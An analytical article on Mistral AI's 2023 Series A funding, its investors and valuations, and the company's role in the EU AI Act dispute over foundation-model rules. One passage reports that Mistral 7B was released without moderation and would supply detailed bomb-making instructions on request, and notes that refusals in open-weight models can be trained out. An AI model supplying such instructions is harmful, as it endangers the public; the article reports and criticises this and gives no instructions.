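# Mistral AI's €385 million Series A and the fight over Europe's AI Act

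## The company, the investors and the terms of the round

Mistral AI is a Paris company that builds large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In December 2023, seven months after its founding and with 22 employees, it announced that it had raised €385 million. The American venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round, at a valuation of about €2 billion.

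In the Le Figaro article *IA : ces champions européens qui s’imposent dans la course*, Mediavilla (2023) called such a valuation unprecedented for a company of that age. The timing also drew attention, because Mistral confirmed its funding on the Monday after EU negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act on Friday 8 December. Mukherjee (2023) reported for Reuters that the company had been lobbying to change the law, with the French government's support. The largest investment came from California, while President Emmanuel Macron was arguing that Europe needed technology companies of its own.

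Mistral makes foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data. Other companies build applications on them. Mistral releases some of its models as open-weight models, so anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters within the terms of a licence. Mistral and its investors usually call these models "open source". OpenAI and Google kept the parameters of their leading models private and charged for access.

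The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, mainly to regulate uses of AI, with heavier duties for riskier uses. By late 2023 the main dispute was over whether makers of foundation models should have duties regardless of how others later used the models. The text was in trilogue, the closed negotiation in which the European Parliament, the Council (the member states) and the Commission settle a law's wording.

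### The founders and the seed money

Mistral AI was founded on 28 April 2023, according to sworn testimony by its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, to a parliamentary inquiry into France's digital dependence (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). Mensch came from Google's DeepMind, where he had worked on Chinchilla, a project on how much training data a model of a given size needs. His co-founders, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, came from Meta, where they had led work on the Llama language models. The founding team also included Cédric O, France's secretary of state for digital affairs until May 2022, and two executives of the French health company Alan.

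Four weeks after starting the company, the founders had raised €105 million. The Irish Times' *Four-week-old AI start-up raises record €105m in European push* (2023), a Financial Times report, put the company's value at €240 million, "including the funds raised", and described the deal as Europe's largest ever seed round (a start-up's first institutional money). Lightspeed Venture Partners, another American firm, led the round. The other investors included Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, the French telecoms billionaire Xavier Niel and the French state investment bank Bpifrance. Mistral had no product, and its first employees had started work only days before. Investors were paying for the founders' experience. A Lightspeed partner reckoned that 80 to 100 people in the world had comparable experience.

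The founders' pitch to those investors is unusually well documented. Smith and Lewin (2023) described it in *See the pitch memo that raised €105m for four-week-old startup Mistral*, and a copy later appeared online as Mistral AI's *mistral.ai strategic memo* (2024). The founders argued that an American oligopoly was forming around a technology that very few people knew how to build. They would challenge it from Europe by releasing good models openly, which would attract researchers and outside developers, while "keeping the strongest and most specialised models reserved for negotiated access". This would be expensive, and they planned to reserve 1,536 of Nvidia's H100 chips from September 2023. They estimated that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had cost a few hundred million dollars.

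Mistral expected to raise its Series A, the first large round after the seed money, in the third quarter of 2024. It estimated that it would need 200 million and hoped to bring in "institutions and states". By the autumn of 2023 it was already looking for $300 million, Clark and Palazzolo reported in *Mistral, a Wannabe OpenAI of Europe, Seeks $300 Million*. The round came about three quarters early and was nearly twice the planned size, and a venture firm led it.

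### What Bloomberg reported and what Mistral announced

The fullest account of the terms appeared about a week before the announcement. On 4 December 2023, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Rival Mistral Nears $2 Billion Valuation With Andreessen Horowitz Backing* (2023) put the round at roughly €450 million. More than €325 million of that was to be equity, and Andreessen Horowitz was in talks to supply €200 million. Nvidia and the software company Salesforce had agreed to add €120 million in convertible debt, a loan that turns into shares later, usually at the next investment round. These figures came from unnamed people, who warned that details might change. Bloomberg's reporters had also seen documents in which each of the three founders agreed to sell more than €1 million of their own shares. Three other insiders, including Cédric O, were also selling.

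Mistral then announced €385 million, which is €60 million above the reported minimum for the equity and about €60 million below the equity and debt together. Perhaps only half the debt came in, and it may be relevant that Mukherjee's list of backers includes Salesforce but not Nvidia. This is a guess, because Bloomberg did not split the debt between the two lenders, the reported equity figure of "more than €325 million" has no upper limit, and the announcement did not divide the total into shares and debt. The founders' share sales look far too small to explain the gap.

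The accounts also disagree on the valuation. Bloomberg reported "about $2 billion", while later reports mostly gave €2 billion, or some $2.16 billion at Bloomberg's own exchange rate. Rounding could explain the difference. Tech.eu's *Mistral AI confirms €385M Series A funding round* noted that Mistral declined to give a number. The best evidence comes from the lead investor's lawyers, Latham & Watkins, whose *Latham Represents a16z on €385 Million Series A Funding Round* (2023) gave a post-money valuation of €2 billion, which includes the new cash.

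Mukherjee named Andreessen Horowitz and Lightspeed as joint leaders of the round. Latham & Watkins named Andreessen Horowitz as leader and Lightspeed as a participant. Orrick, which represented Mistral, also named Andreessen Horowitz as the sole leader in *Shaping the Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2023). The two law firms' account is preferable because both worked on the deal.

General Catalyst, Salesforce, Conviction, Elad Gil and Emerson Collective were the American investors who joined the leader. European investors included the bank BNP Paribas, the shipping company CMA CGM, the Belgian holding company Sofina, the German venture firm La Famiglia, and Motier Ventures, the family office of the owners of Galeries Lafayette. Verdict, citing Bloomberg, also listed Bpifrance.

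The investment by Bpifrance, a public bank, is the least transparent. In June 2023 Bpifrance (2023) publicised its share in the seed round as its first major investment in generative AI, without saying how much it put in. It later told the French news site Electron Libre that it had invested again in the second round that year. It kept the amount confidential despite repeated requests, according to Electron Libre's *The BPI’s Opaque Dual Investment in Mistral AI*.

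### What the money bought

If the whole €385 million bought shares at a €2 billion post-money valuation, the round's investors received 19.25% of the company. Their initial stake was smaller if any of the money was convertible debt, which had not yet become shares. Andreessen Horowitz's reported €200 million would have bought 10%, but that amount is also uncertain. Bloomberg described talks, and Mediavilla wrote that the firm had reportedly put in "up to" €200 million.

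Subtracting the €385 million raised gives a pre-money valuation of €1.615 billion. The seed investors had valued Mistral at €240 million in June, including the cash they put in. Six months and one model release later, the pre-money valuation was about 6.7 times that figure.

The same calculation gives a more surprising result for the seed round. If all €105 million bought new shares at a €240 million valuation, the seed investors took nearly 44% of the company and left about 56% to the founders, their associates and staff. The Series A would have reduced that 56% to roughly 45%, yet Mediavilla wrote that the founders still controlled the capital. On these numbers, the size of their holding would not have been enough to secure control, but they could have kept it if their shares carried extra votes, if a shareholders' agreement protected them, or if the other owners were too scattered to act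 together.

### Andreessen Horowitz's reasons, and Mistral 7B

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published its reasons for investing when it announced the deal. The firm's partners compared AI to open-source programs such as Linux and Postgres, which much of modern computing runs on. They credited the success of these programs to the community around them, since no single team of engineers can catch every bug, but thousands of outsiders with access to the code can find faults and submit fixes. "AI is no different," they wrote. They pointed to the developers who were already testing, modifying and red-teaming open models (attacking them on purpose to find weaknesses), and judged this the most promising route to AI that people could trust. They also listed "less restrictive filtering" alongside efficiency among the merits of Mistral's models.

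Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023 without any moderation mechanism. According to Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023), the model could give detailed instructions for making a bomb, a request that Meta's Llama, ChatGPT and Google's Bard refused. Sifted did not say whether the instructions would have worked. "It was not a mistake," Mensch told a conference audience. He thought the safest method was to build a model that could answer anything and then instruct it in what it may answer. He compared a model to a programming language, which people can use to write useful software or malware, and placed the responsibility for safe distribution on the "application maker", the company that builds a product on the model. He accepted, however, that companies like Mistral should supply the tools for adding guardrails.

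The argument from software works for faults that users want fixed. When someone finds a security hole in Linux, the maintainers repair it and users install the repair because the hole endangers them. A person who wants bomb instructions from Mistral 7B has no reason to install a fix, and Mistral cannot recall the copy on that person's computer. A large community may well make an open-weight model more reliable for honest users, but it does much less to stop dishonest ones, for whom "less restrictive filtering" is a convenience.

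In Mensch's defence, refusals trained into an open-weight model are weak protection anyway, since a competent developer can train them out. If so, Llama's refusals added less safety than they seemed to, and the controls that an application maker puts around a finished product may be the ones that last. I think this is right, but it applies only when there is an application maker.

 Someone who downloads the weights for private use answers to nobody but themselves.

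It is also hard to reconcile with the founders' seed memo, in which they called safety one of their "North stars" and promised staged releases and early access for a red team, so that the models could "only be used for purposes aligned with our values". No developer can guarantee that for a model whose weights anyone may download and alter, however much it tests the model before release.

In December, Mistral kept to its open approach by launching Mixtral 8x7B, another open-weight model, alongside the funding news. The model uses a sparse mixture of experts, in which a routing component sends each piece of text through only a few of the network's several groups of parameters, so it takes less computation to run than its full size implies. On the same day, Mistral opened a test version of its commercial platform with three levels of paid access. The partners at a16z described Mistral as dedicated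 to bringing open-source models to the world, but the seed investors had read a more qualified plan, in which open models would attract developers and the best models would be available only under contract.

### American money in a European champion

Mensch's statement on the round described the aim as "a European champion with a global vocation", but Americans were paying for it. Mediavilla used Mistral as his example of European investors' timidity over large sums. He cited figures from the investment firm Atomico showing that investors put €26.3 billion into AI in the United States and €5.8 billion in Europe in the first nine months of 2023. He added that European AI companies also depended on American suppliers. They needed Nvidia's chips to train their models, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated the cloud services through which they reached business customers.

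When the seed round closed, Cédric O had made the nationalist case to the Financial Times: "We do not want all the value to be captured by foreign companies." Under oath in May 2026, before the same inquiry that heard Mensch, he said that a company can take foreign capital and remain independent, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026). He gave the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who owns about 21% of his company but whose control of it nobody doubts. But he also said that a country that always raises its money abroad comes to depend on those who lend it, and that when a French start-up succeeds, American pensioners collect the gains.

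Zuckerberg controls Meta because his shares carry ten votes each. The comparison therefore shows only that founders can keep control with a small holding if the company's rules favour them, not what Mistral's rules are. The investor a16z gained a voice inside the company through its partner Anjney Midha, who had sat on Mistral's board for more than a year by February 2025, according to Sifted's *A16z’s Anjney Midha on backing Mistral, Black Forest Labs* (2025). In that interview Midha said that Europe's most urgent problem was slow adoption by large companies, and not necessarily its regulators.

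The day before O testified, Mensch was asked at his own hearing whether Americans could buy Mistral. He replied that venture capital firms held less than 30% of the capital, that the company turned down approaches and that it meant to stay independent and eventually list its shares. He conceded the economic loss but said that only part of an American fund's profit stays in the United States. The managers' share goes there, while the investors' share partly returns to Europe, because such funds raise money all over the world. The 30% figure excludes stakes held by industrial shareholders, banks and the French state.

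He also said that Mistral would gladly have taken money from European venture investors, but that there were none. This is not literally true, since La Famiglia invested in the 2023 round, but it is more plausible as a claim about size. O told the inquiry that a good European team could raise €10 million to €30 million fairly easily, and that the shortage began when a company needed to grow. A single cheque of €200 million was far more than that.

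### What the early stake became

Mistral has raised money three more times. In June 2024 it raised €468 million in equity and €132 million in debt at a reported valuation of €5.8 billion, according to Cafetech's *Mistral AI au sommet de la French Tech*. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML led a €1.7 billion round in September 2025, which valued Mistral at €11.7 billion post-money, according to Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025). In September 2026, Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* announced a Series D of €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion.

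Each round created new shares, so every existing holding became a smaller percentage of the company, which investors call dilution. The last column below tracks a 10% stake from December 2023, assuming its owner bought no more shares. The calculation treats the 2024 valuation as post-money and ignores employee share options and any later conversion of debt into shares.

| Round | Raised | Valuation | Share sold, at most | What is left of a 10% stake |
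|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed, June 2023 | €105 million | €240 million | 43.8% | – |
| Series A, December 2023 | €385 million | €2 billion | 19.3% | 10% |
| Series B, June 2024 | €600 million, including €132 million debt | €5.8 billion | 8.1% (equity only) | 9.2% |
| Series C, September 2025 | €1.7 billion | €11.7 billion | 14.5% | 7.9% |
| Series D, September 2026 | €3 billion | €21 billion | 14.3% | 6.7% |

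On those assumptions, €200 million invested in 2023 had become a holding worth about €1.4 billion, seven times the original amount. Multiplying €21 billion by 10% would give €2.1 billion, which overstates the holding's value by half. If the €200 million report was right and a16z sold nothing, its actual stake is larger than 6.7%, because it invested again in all three later rounds.

The lead investors have also changed. Samsung Electronics led the Series D, and the co-leads included the Scaleup Europe Fund, a roughly €5 billion vehicle that the European Commission set up so that Europe's largest technology companies would not have to raise money abroad, as TNW's *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* explained.

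## The dispute over foundation-model rules while the money was being raised

Lightspeed's *Building With Mistral* (2023) announced Mistral's seed round on 13 June 2023. The next day, the European Parliament adopted its position on the AI Act, which put duties on the makers of all foundation models, regardless of how they were used.

Kohn and van Neerven (2023) recount in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* that EU governments had already changed their minds about foundation models several times. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for them. A Council draft under the Slovenian presidency left general-purpose AI outside the law unless someone sold or used it for a regulated purpose. In 2022, under the French presidency, the Council reversed this and proposed obligations for general-purpose systems that might end up in high-risk uses. The Czech presidency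 then made those obligations heavier. In November 2023, France opposed the kind of regulation that the Council had moved towards under its presidency.

### An apparent consensus on tiers

In the autumn the negotiators moved towards a tiered approach, with light duties for every foundation model and stricter ones for the most powerful. Spain, which then held the Council presidency, circulated a three-tier version before the trilogue of 24 October. All developers would document their models and report the results of internal red-teaming. Developers of "very capable" models, identified by the computing power used in training, would have further duties. A third tier would cover widely used general-purpose systems, identified by their number of registered users. These details come from *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a statement that the European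 AI Forum, an industry association, issued on the day of the trilogue with three companies, including the German developer Aleph Alpha.

After the trilogue, an agreement on tiered rules looked likely. The stricter duties would have fallen mostly on American companies. In *AI #38*, Zvi quotes the Brussels journalist Luca Bertuzzi as saying this was the unofficial purpose, because it gave smaller European companies lighter rules.

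Spain presented a draft on 5 November that would require every provider to supply technical documentation and prove that it complied with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models would also have to register them in a public database, assess systemic risks and accept auditing obligations. The Council wanted the Commission to define "most powerful" within 18 months of the law taking effect, while Parliament wanted the definition in the Act itself. Two days later Spain proposed that the Commission alone should enforce some of these duties, with the power to demand access to a model, according to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023). Spain also wanted to abolish the exemptions for open-source models, according to Mangin's *‘AI Act’, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*. This mattered to Mistral because its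 only released model was open-weight.

### Three governments object

On 9 November, in the Council's telecommunications working party, France and Germany, supported by Italy, opposed any rules for foundation models. They argued that the tiered rules amounted to a "regulation in the regulation" and endangered innovation and the Act's risk-based approach.

Parliament's negotiators ended a technical meeting early the next day. This meeting was separate from that of the working party, which belongs to the Council, though Kohn and van Neerven treat the two as one. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes a participant, Kai Zenner, who dates the walkout to the Friday. Zenner, who advised the German MEP Axel Voss, said that as he left the room he would have given the law a 0% or 10% chance of passing. By the following Wednesday he put the chance of finishing before the 2024 elections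 at about even.

On 18 November 2023, Italy, France and Germany circulated their alternative, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*. They argued that the risks lie in applications of AI and not in the technology. They accepted rules for general-purpose AI systems such as ChatGPT, but for the underlying models they wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" and opposed a two-tier scheme. The mandatory element was a model card describing how a model works, what it can do and where its limits lie. Their examples of its contents were the number of parameters, the intended use, and the results of bias studies and red-teaming. A governance body could check the cards, and the authority would make suspected violations public.

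The paper proposed no sanctions at first. After an observation period of unspecified length, the EU could create a sanction system if developers had repeatedly failed to correct reported breaches of the transparency requirements. It would first have to analyse the failures and carry out an impact assessment. A developer could therefore have ignored its one mandatory duty for some time with no penalty beyond bad publicity.

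Reuters, in a report carried by Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023), expected the agreement to speed up the talks, but a Parliament official told Euractiv, "This is a declaration of war" (*France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models*, 2023). Voss also rejected the paper, according to Meyer's *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (2023), arguing that even minimum standards for self-regulation would need the transparency and cybersecurity duties that Parliament was already requesting.

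On 19 November the Commission offered a compromise that kept the tiers but softened them, with model cards for everyone and additional monitoring for models that posed a systemic risk. But at a technical meeting on 27 November, the Spanish presidency of the Council told Parliament that it would not go beyond codes of conduct, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. The MEPs would accept a code only alongside some binding duties.

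The final trilogue opened on 6 December with a session that lasted 22 hours. IAPP (2023) reported that by early on 7 December the negotiators had provisional terms for general-purpose models, and that the remaining dispute was mainly about police use of AI. Talks resumed on 8 December and produced a deal that night. The deal kept binding rules for models, though they were weaker than Parliament had wanted.

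### Mensch's argument and the reply to it

In the week between the walkout and the joint paper, Mensch wrote that "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage," in a statement that Willison (2023) quoted on 16 November. He returned to his October comparison with programming languages, adding that governments ban malware but not the language C. He described language models as a more abstract way of programming computers and saw nothing in their behaviour that called for different treatment.

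In a podcast interview that TubeGraph summarises, Mensch argued that model makers would still have to behave well. He expected regulators to press application makers to show that their products worked safely, and application makers to make demands of their model suppliers in turn. He called this "second order pressure".

His argument is strongest for harms that depend on context. A recruitment tool and a video game can run on the same model, and the maker of the recruitment tool is best placed to test whether it discriminates between applicants. The comparison with C is much weaker. C contains no instructions for making a bomb, but Mistral 7B would supply them on request. A model's user may also be able to get malware just by asking, without the knowledge a programmer needs to write it. A C program's behaviour also follows from published rules, while a model's behaviour depends on training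 data that often nobody outside the developer has seen.

Second-order pressure works only if application makers can recognise a bad model and switch to another supplier. A small software firm may be unable to do either. The pressure is also weak when a firm's product harms people who are not its customers, unless the law makes the firm pay for the harm.

Philipp Hacker, a law professor, replied on economic grounds in Verfassungsblog's *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* (2023) that fixing an error a thousand times in deployment is worse than fixing it once at the source. The principle is that the law should put a duty on the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. If a fix would cost the model's developer F, and without it each of n application makers must spend c, the developer should do the work whenever F is less than n × c. For a popular model, n may be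 in the thousands. In Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), Jascha Bareis made the same complaint about the joint paper, saying it shifted compliance and liability costs to public agencies and small businesses.

The calculation depends on one fix working for everybody. That is reasonable for security flaws in the model itself, and for documentation, because application makers cannot reconstruct training data they have never seen. It is not true of the recruitment tool, which needs its own test however good the model is.

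Hacker accepted that a developer's fix may not last in an open-weight model, so he proposed banning fully open release above a certain level, for example 10^23 training operations or the performance of GPT-3.5. The ban would have covered Mixtral, which he said rivalled GPT-3.5. It could well have ended Mistral's open releases, but Kohn and van Neerven describe nothing like it in the negotiators' drafts.

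Hacker's argument is stronger when applied to the drafts under negotiation. Mensch gave good reasons to regulate uses, but the AI Act already did that, and the Spanish draft would have added duties for models without removing those for uses. His comparison with the programming language C does not show that documentation and risk assessment by the developer would add nothing, which is what he needed to show.

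### European champions

The governments also argued that regulation would hurt Europe's competitiveness. European developers were behind American ones in computing resources, funding, data and talent, and France and Germany feared that regulation would slow the Europeans just as they were catching up. VentureBeat quoted the German economy minister, Robert Habeck, as saying that Europe would not have won much if it had the best regulation but no European companies.

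The tiered approach already met much of this concern, because it put the heaviest duties on the leaders. Zvi searched Mistral's objections for a specific requirement that would cause the company trouble and found none. Yet the governments opposed the tiers too. According to The Decoder, their reason was that customers might trust the smaller European providers less if a code bound only the large, mainly American ones. This is a sensible argument for holding everyone to the same standard, but not for making that standard weak.

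The cost of compliance is a better argument. Paperwork is a greater burden for a company with 22 employees than for Google. Hacker cited a study that estimated compliance at roughly 1% of development costs for models trained with about 10^24 operations. If much of that cost is fixed, the share would be higher for smaller models, but it would have to be many times higher to endanger a company raising hundreds of millions of euros.

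Mistral may also have been thinking ahead. Its founders meant to compete with OpenAI's best models, so the upper tier would have applied to Mistral if they succeeded.

Aleph Alpha had a similar role in Berlin. It met ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, met the whole German government at a cabinet retreat in August. Another watchdog, LobbyControl, obtained papers in which the company asked for the rules to cover only applications.

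Aleph Alpha's public position was more accommodating. The European AI Forum statement, which it co-signed on 24 October, did not oppose tiers in general. The signatories rejected computing power as the measure, and overstated their case by denying any correlation between training computation and capability. But they accepted documentation and internal red-teaming for all foundation models, and proposed outside testing and audits for closed ones. Developers who published their models and risk documentation would have had no further obligations, which would have suited Mistral well. Less than four weeks later, the German government signed a paper proposing lighter obligations for developers than Aleph Alpha had publicly offered to accept. The company may have privately wanted looser rules, or the government may have had its own reasons.

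### Mistral's access to the French government

Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that lobbying by Mistral and Aleph Alpha "tipped the scales". Its evidence that Mistral had access to policymakers is convincing. Mistral's representatives met Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's digital department, to discuss generative AI just over two months after the company was created. Mensch and O both sat on the French government's advisory committee on generative AI. Mistral opened a Brussels lobbying office over the summer, with O in charge of EU relations, according to the group's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023).

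Representatives of Mistral and Dust, another French start-up, also dined with Macron at the Élysée. Afterwards Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote that for the first time in his life he had said something one week and seen the state announce something based on it the next. His remark is the most striking evidence reviewed here, but he did not speak for Mistral, and the quotation does not mention the AI Act.

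O also helped initiate an open letter, published at the end of June 2023 and signed by about 150 European companies, which warned that the Act would jeopardise Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty. The other two initiators were René Obermann, chairman of Airbus, and Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, founding partner of the venture firm La Famiglia. SiliconANGLE's *Generating mania* lists La Famiglia among the backers of Mistral's seed round earlier that month, so two of the three initiators had ties to Mistral. Mistral's interests cannot explain a campaign of that size, however, because the many other signatories had their own reasons to sign.

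Mistral's access to officials did not always win their agreement. A senior Commission official had met the company in the summer, but the text the Commission proposed in November kept the stricter tier. Meta, Google, Renault and Dassault Systèmes also sat on the French committee, so Mistral was not the only company heard there.

The resemblance between Mensch's argument and the joint paper does not settle the matter either. His November statement came two days before the paper but a week after France had declared its opposition. The idea of regulating uses also predated Mistral. The Commission had based its whole 2021 proposal on it.

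The change in the French position is better evidence. Under France's presidency in 2022, the Council had added obligations for general-purpose AI, and O, as a minister, had called for more regulation that year. By November 2023 France opposed rules for the models, and IAPP reported that France and Germany were openly arguing that companies such as Mistral would suffer. Mistral's existence very probably influenced French policy. It is less clear that its lobbying did, because a government that wants a national champion may protect one without being asked. Bertuzzi plausibly attributed the opposition to a strong push from the two companies, but proving this would require the government's own papers or testimony from officials who took part. A purely corporate explanation also fits Italy poorly, because none of these accounts names an Italian developer behind its support.

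### The two calendars

| 2023 | AI Act | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| 13–14 June | Parliament adopts its position | Seed round announced |
| October | Trilogue leans towards tiers | O warns that the Act could kill the company |
| 5–10 November | Spanish draft; three governments object; MEPs walk out | |
| 16–19 November | Joint paper; Commission compromise | Mensch's statement circulates |
| 27 November | Council presidency offers only codes of conduct | |
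| 4 December | | Bloomberg reports the terms of the Series A |
| 6–7 December | Provisional terms for general-purpose models | |
| 8 December | Deal reached overnight | Mixtral released through a download link |
| 11 December | | Series A announced |

The investors had negotiated a valuation of about €2 billion before the final trilogue began. Yet O had told an interviewer in October that the Act "could kill Mistral" or allow it to grow, depending on its final shape, with "a lot of gray zone in between". As the company's chief lobbyist, he had a strong incentive to stress the danger.

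The investors may have given the threat of regulation little weight. The deal on the AI Act was provisional, and VentureBeat noted that the law would not take effect until two years after final approval, a long time for a seven-month-old company. But the price does not prove that they thought the risk was small. An investor who valued Mistral at €2.5 billion under a mild law and at nothing under a harsh one would still value it at €2 billion if they saw a 20% chance of the harsh one.

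They may instead have expected negotiators to soften the rules. The timing best fits this explanation, because when the terms leaked, the EU's three largest economies opposed binding duties for models and the Council presidency had offered Parliament only codes of conduct. Anyone who followed the trade press knew this. If the talks had collapsed, there would have been no AI Act for the time being, which would have done Mistral little harm.

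Or investors may have found even the stricter drafts manageable. *Will regulation help or hinder AI innovation in Europe?*, a July 2023 feature in The Irish Times, had suggested that balanced regulation could give Mistral an advantage over American rivals. For a developer outside the top tier, the Spanish draft mostly required documentation and proof of copyright compliance. Mensch later called the Act "perfectly manageable", but he meant the final version, so his remark is weak evidence of what investors thought of the drafts. The most likely explanation is some combination of a softer law and bearable compliance costs, though no investor has confirmed it.

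There is little evidence that the investors lobbied on the Act, apart from the role of La Famiglia's zu Fürstenberg in the open letter. Ian Hogarth, who chaired Britain's AI Safety Institute, wrote in a November post that Zvi quotes that American venture capital firms were lobbying the EU, but he named none. Corporate Europe Observatory had good reason to look for American money behind the campaign, but it mentions neither Andreessen Horowitz nor Lightspeed, and no other evidence has emerged that either firm lobbied on the Act.

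## What the AI Act finally required of Mistral

The December 2023 deal became Regulation 2024/1689, which uses the term "general-purpose AI models" for what negotiators had called foundation models. The law sets basic duties for providers of all such models and heavier ones for providers of models with "systemic risk". A provider is the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name.

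### The basic duties and the open-weight exemption

*Article 53* sets out the basic duties. A provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, including the results, and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. It must also tell application makers enough about the model's capabilities and limits for them to meet their own legal obligations. It needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes detecting and respecting notices from owners who do not want their works mined for data. It must also publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content.

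These duties apply to nearly all commercial language models. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a language model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 computing operations. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes that as typical of a model with one billion parameters. Philipp Hacker had suggested the same figure as a possible threshold for banning fully open release, so his ban could have covered nearly every model the law now regulates.

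Open-weight models are exempt from both documentation duties, but not from the two on copyright and training content. To qualify, the provider must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model. According to the Commission's FAQ, the provider must also not monetise this access. Mistral Large 3, which Mistral (2025) released under the standard Apache 2.0 open-source licence, should qualify unless it poses systemic risk. Its successor, Mistral Large 4, is less certain to qualify, because Franzen (2026) reported that Mistral planned a custom licence. Models that Mistral offers only through paid access get no exemption.

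The exemption weakens Mensch's case for leaving safety to pressure from customers, because under it application makers have no right to the documentation they would need to demand improvements.

### The duties above the threshold

A model carries systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under *Article 51* (European Commission edition), a model is presumed to meet this test once its training has used more than 10^25 operations in total. The Commission can also designate a model below that level.

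*Article 55*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds four duties. The provider must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents to the AI Office; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against security threats. The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached or will reach the threshold. It can argue then that the model is not among the most capable, but the duties apply unless the Commission agrees.

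Open-weight models are not exempt from these duties, but some of the duties fit them badly, and most of the useful work has to happen before release. There is little point in guarding weights against theft after publishing them, and Mistral cannot monitor incidents on other people's computers. Responsibility also does not easily pass to whoever alters the model. The Commission treats them as a new provider only if the alteration uses more than a third of the original training computation, and removing a model's refusals takes far less.

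### Did Mistral win?

The table compares the law with the two positions from 2023. Parliament's demands come from Article 28b of the text it adopted that June.

| Duty | Parliament, June 2023 | Joint paper, November 2023 | The Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | All models | A model card for each model | All models, except open-weight ones below the threshold |
| Training data and copyright | Summary of copyrighted training data for generative models | No binding duty | Copyright policy and training summary for all models |
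| Risk assessment and mitigation | All models, covering health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy | No binding duty | Above the threshold only |
| Cybersecurity | All models | No binding duty | Above the threshold only |
| Exemption for open-weight models | None | None | From documentation, below the threshold |
| Penalties | Fines | None at first | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

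VentureBeat wrote in December 2023 that Mistral seemed to have succeeded in its lobbying, citing the broad exemptions for open-source models. This is largely right for the models Mistral had released by then. Mistral 7B and Mixtral were far below the threshold, so the law would require only a copyright policy and a training summary. In one respect this was less than the three governments had proposed, because they wanted to require a model card for open-weight models too.

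Corporate Europe Observatory, on the opposite side of the debate, reached a similar conclusion. It complained that the negotiators had deleted most of the binding obligations Parliament wanted, such as fundamental rights checks, and left only transparency rules for models below the threshold. The table supports this. The group also wrote in early 2024 that GPT-4 was the only system above the threshold. The research group Epoch AI has since estimated, however, that Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra used about 5 × 10^25 operations, five times the threshold. Its estimate for Mistral Large, released in February 2024, is also slightly above the threshold.

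Days after the deal, Hacker called the minimum standards "a tiger too toothless" in a post for Verfassungsblog. He wanted to require cybersecurity, red-teaming against illegal content and content moderation for all foundation models. He thought the computation threshold was too high, because models trained with around 10^24 operations already posed serious risks and developers were making smaller models more capable. This criticism is fair, since a better training method can make a model more dangerous without using more computation.

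Still, the governments lost on the principle they had fought for. The Act contains the binding rules, second tier and fines that their joint paper had sought to avoid or postpone. The codes of conduct they wanted survived as a Code of Practice, but companies use it to show that they comply with binding duties. A company that rejects the Code must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

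Mensch told Le Monde that the Act was "perfectly manageable", but he still objected to disclosing business secrets, as Corporate Europe Observatory reported. The Act protects business secrets in the information a provider gives application makers and requires authorities to keep the provider's documentation confidential, so his objection is strongest for the public training summary. His assessment is hard to reconcile with Cédric O's warning that the Act could kill the company, unless the danger came entirely from provisions that negotiators removed. The assessment does not show that Parliament's version would have been unmanageable, because Mistral never had to comply with it.

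### Has Mistral crossed the threshold?

A standard approximation gives the computation needed to train a language model:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A model processes text in word fragments called tokens. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per active parameter, and correcting the parameters during training takes about four more. In a mixture-of-experts model, only the parameters used for a given token count as active.

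Mistral Large 4 has a trillion parameters, of which 52 billion are active, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Dividing 10^25 by 6 × 52 billion gives about 32 trillion tokens. Franzen gave 49 billion active parameters, which would raise the result to 34 trillion tokens. The 52 billion figure is higher because it includes the layers that convert text into the model's internal representation and back, according to Maier (2026) in *Le Chonk on the Scales*.

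The training compute can also be estimated from the hardware, without a token count. Franzen reported that Mistral trained the model for roughly two months on 4,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, while Maier put the number at 3,800. Each chip has a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision. Large training runs typically achieve 30% to 50% of peak, according to Epoch AI's guide to such estimates. Over 60 days, this gives between 1.5 × 10^25 and 2.6 × 10^25 operations.

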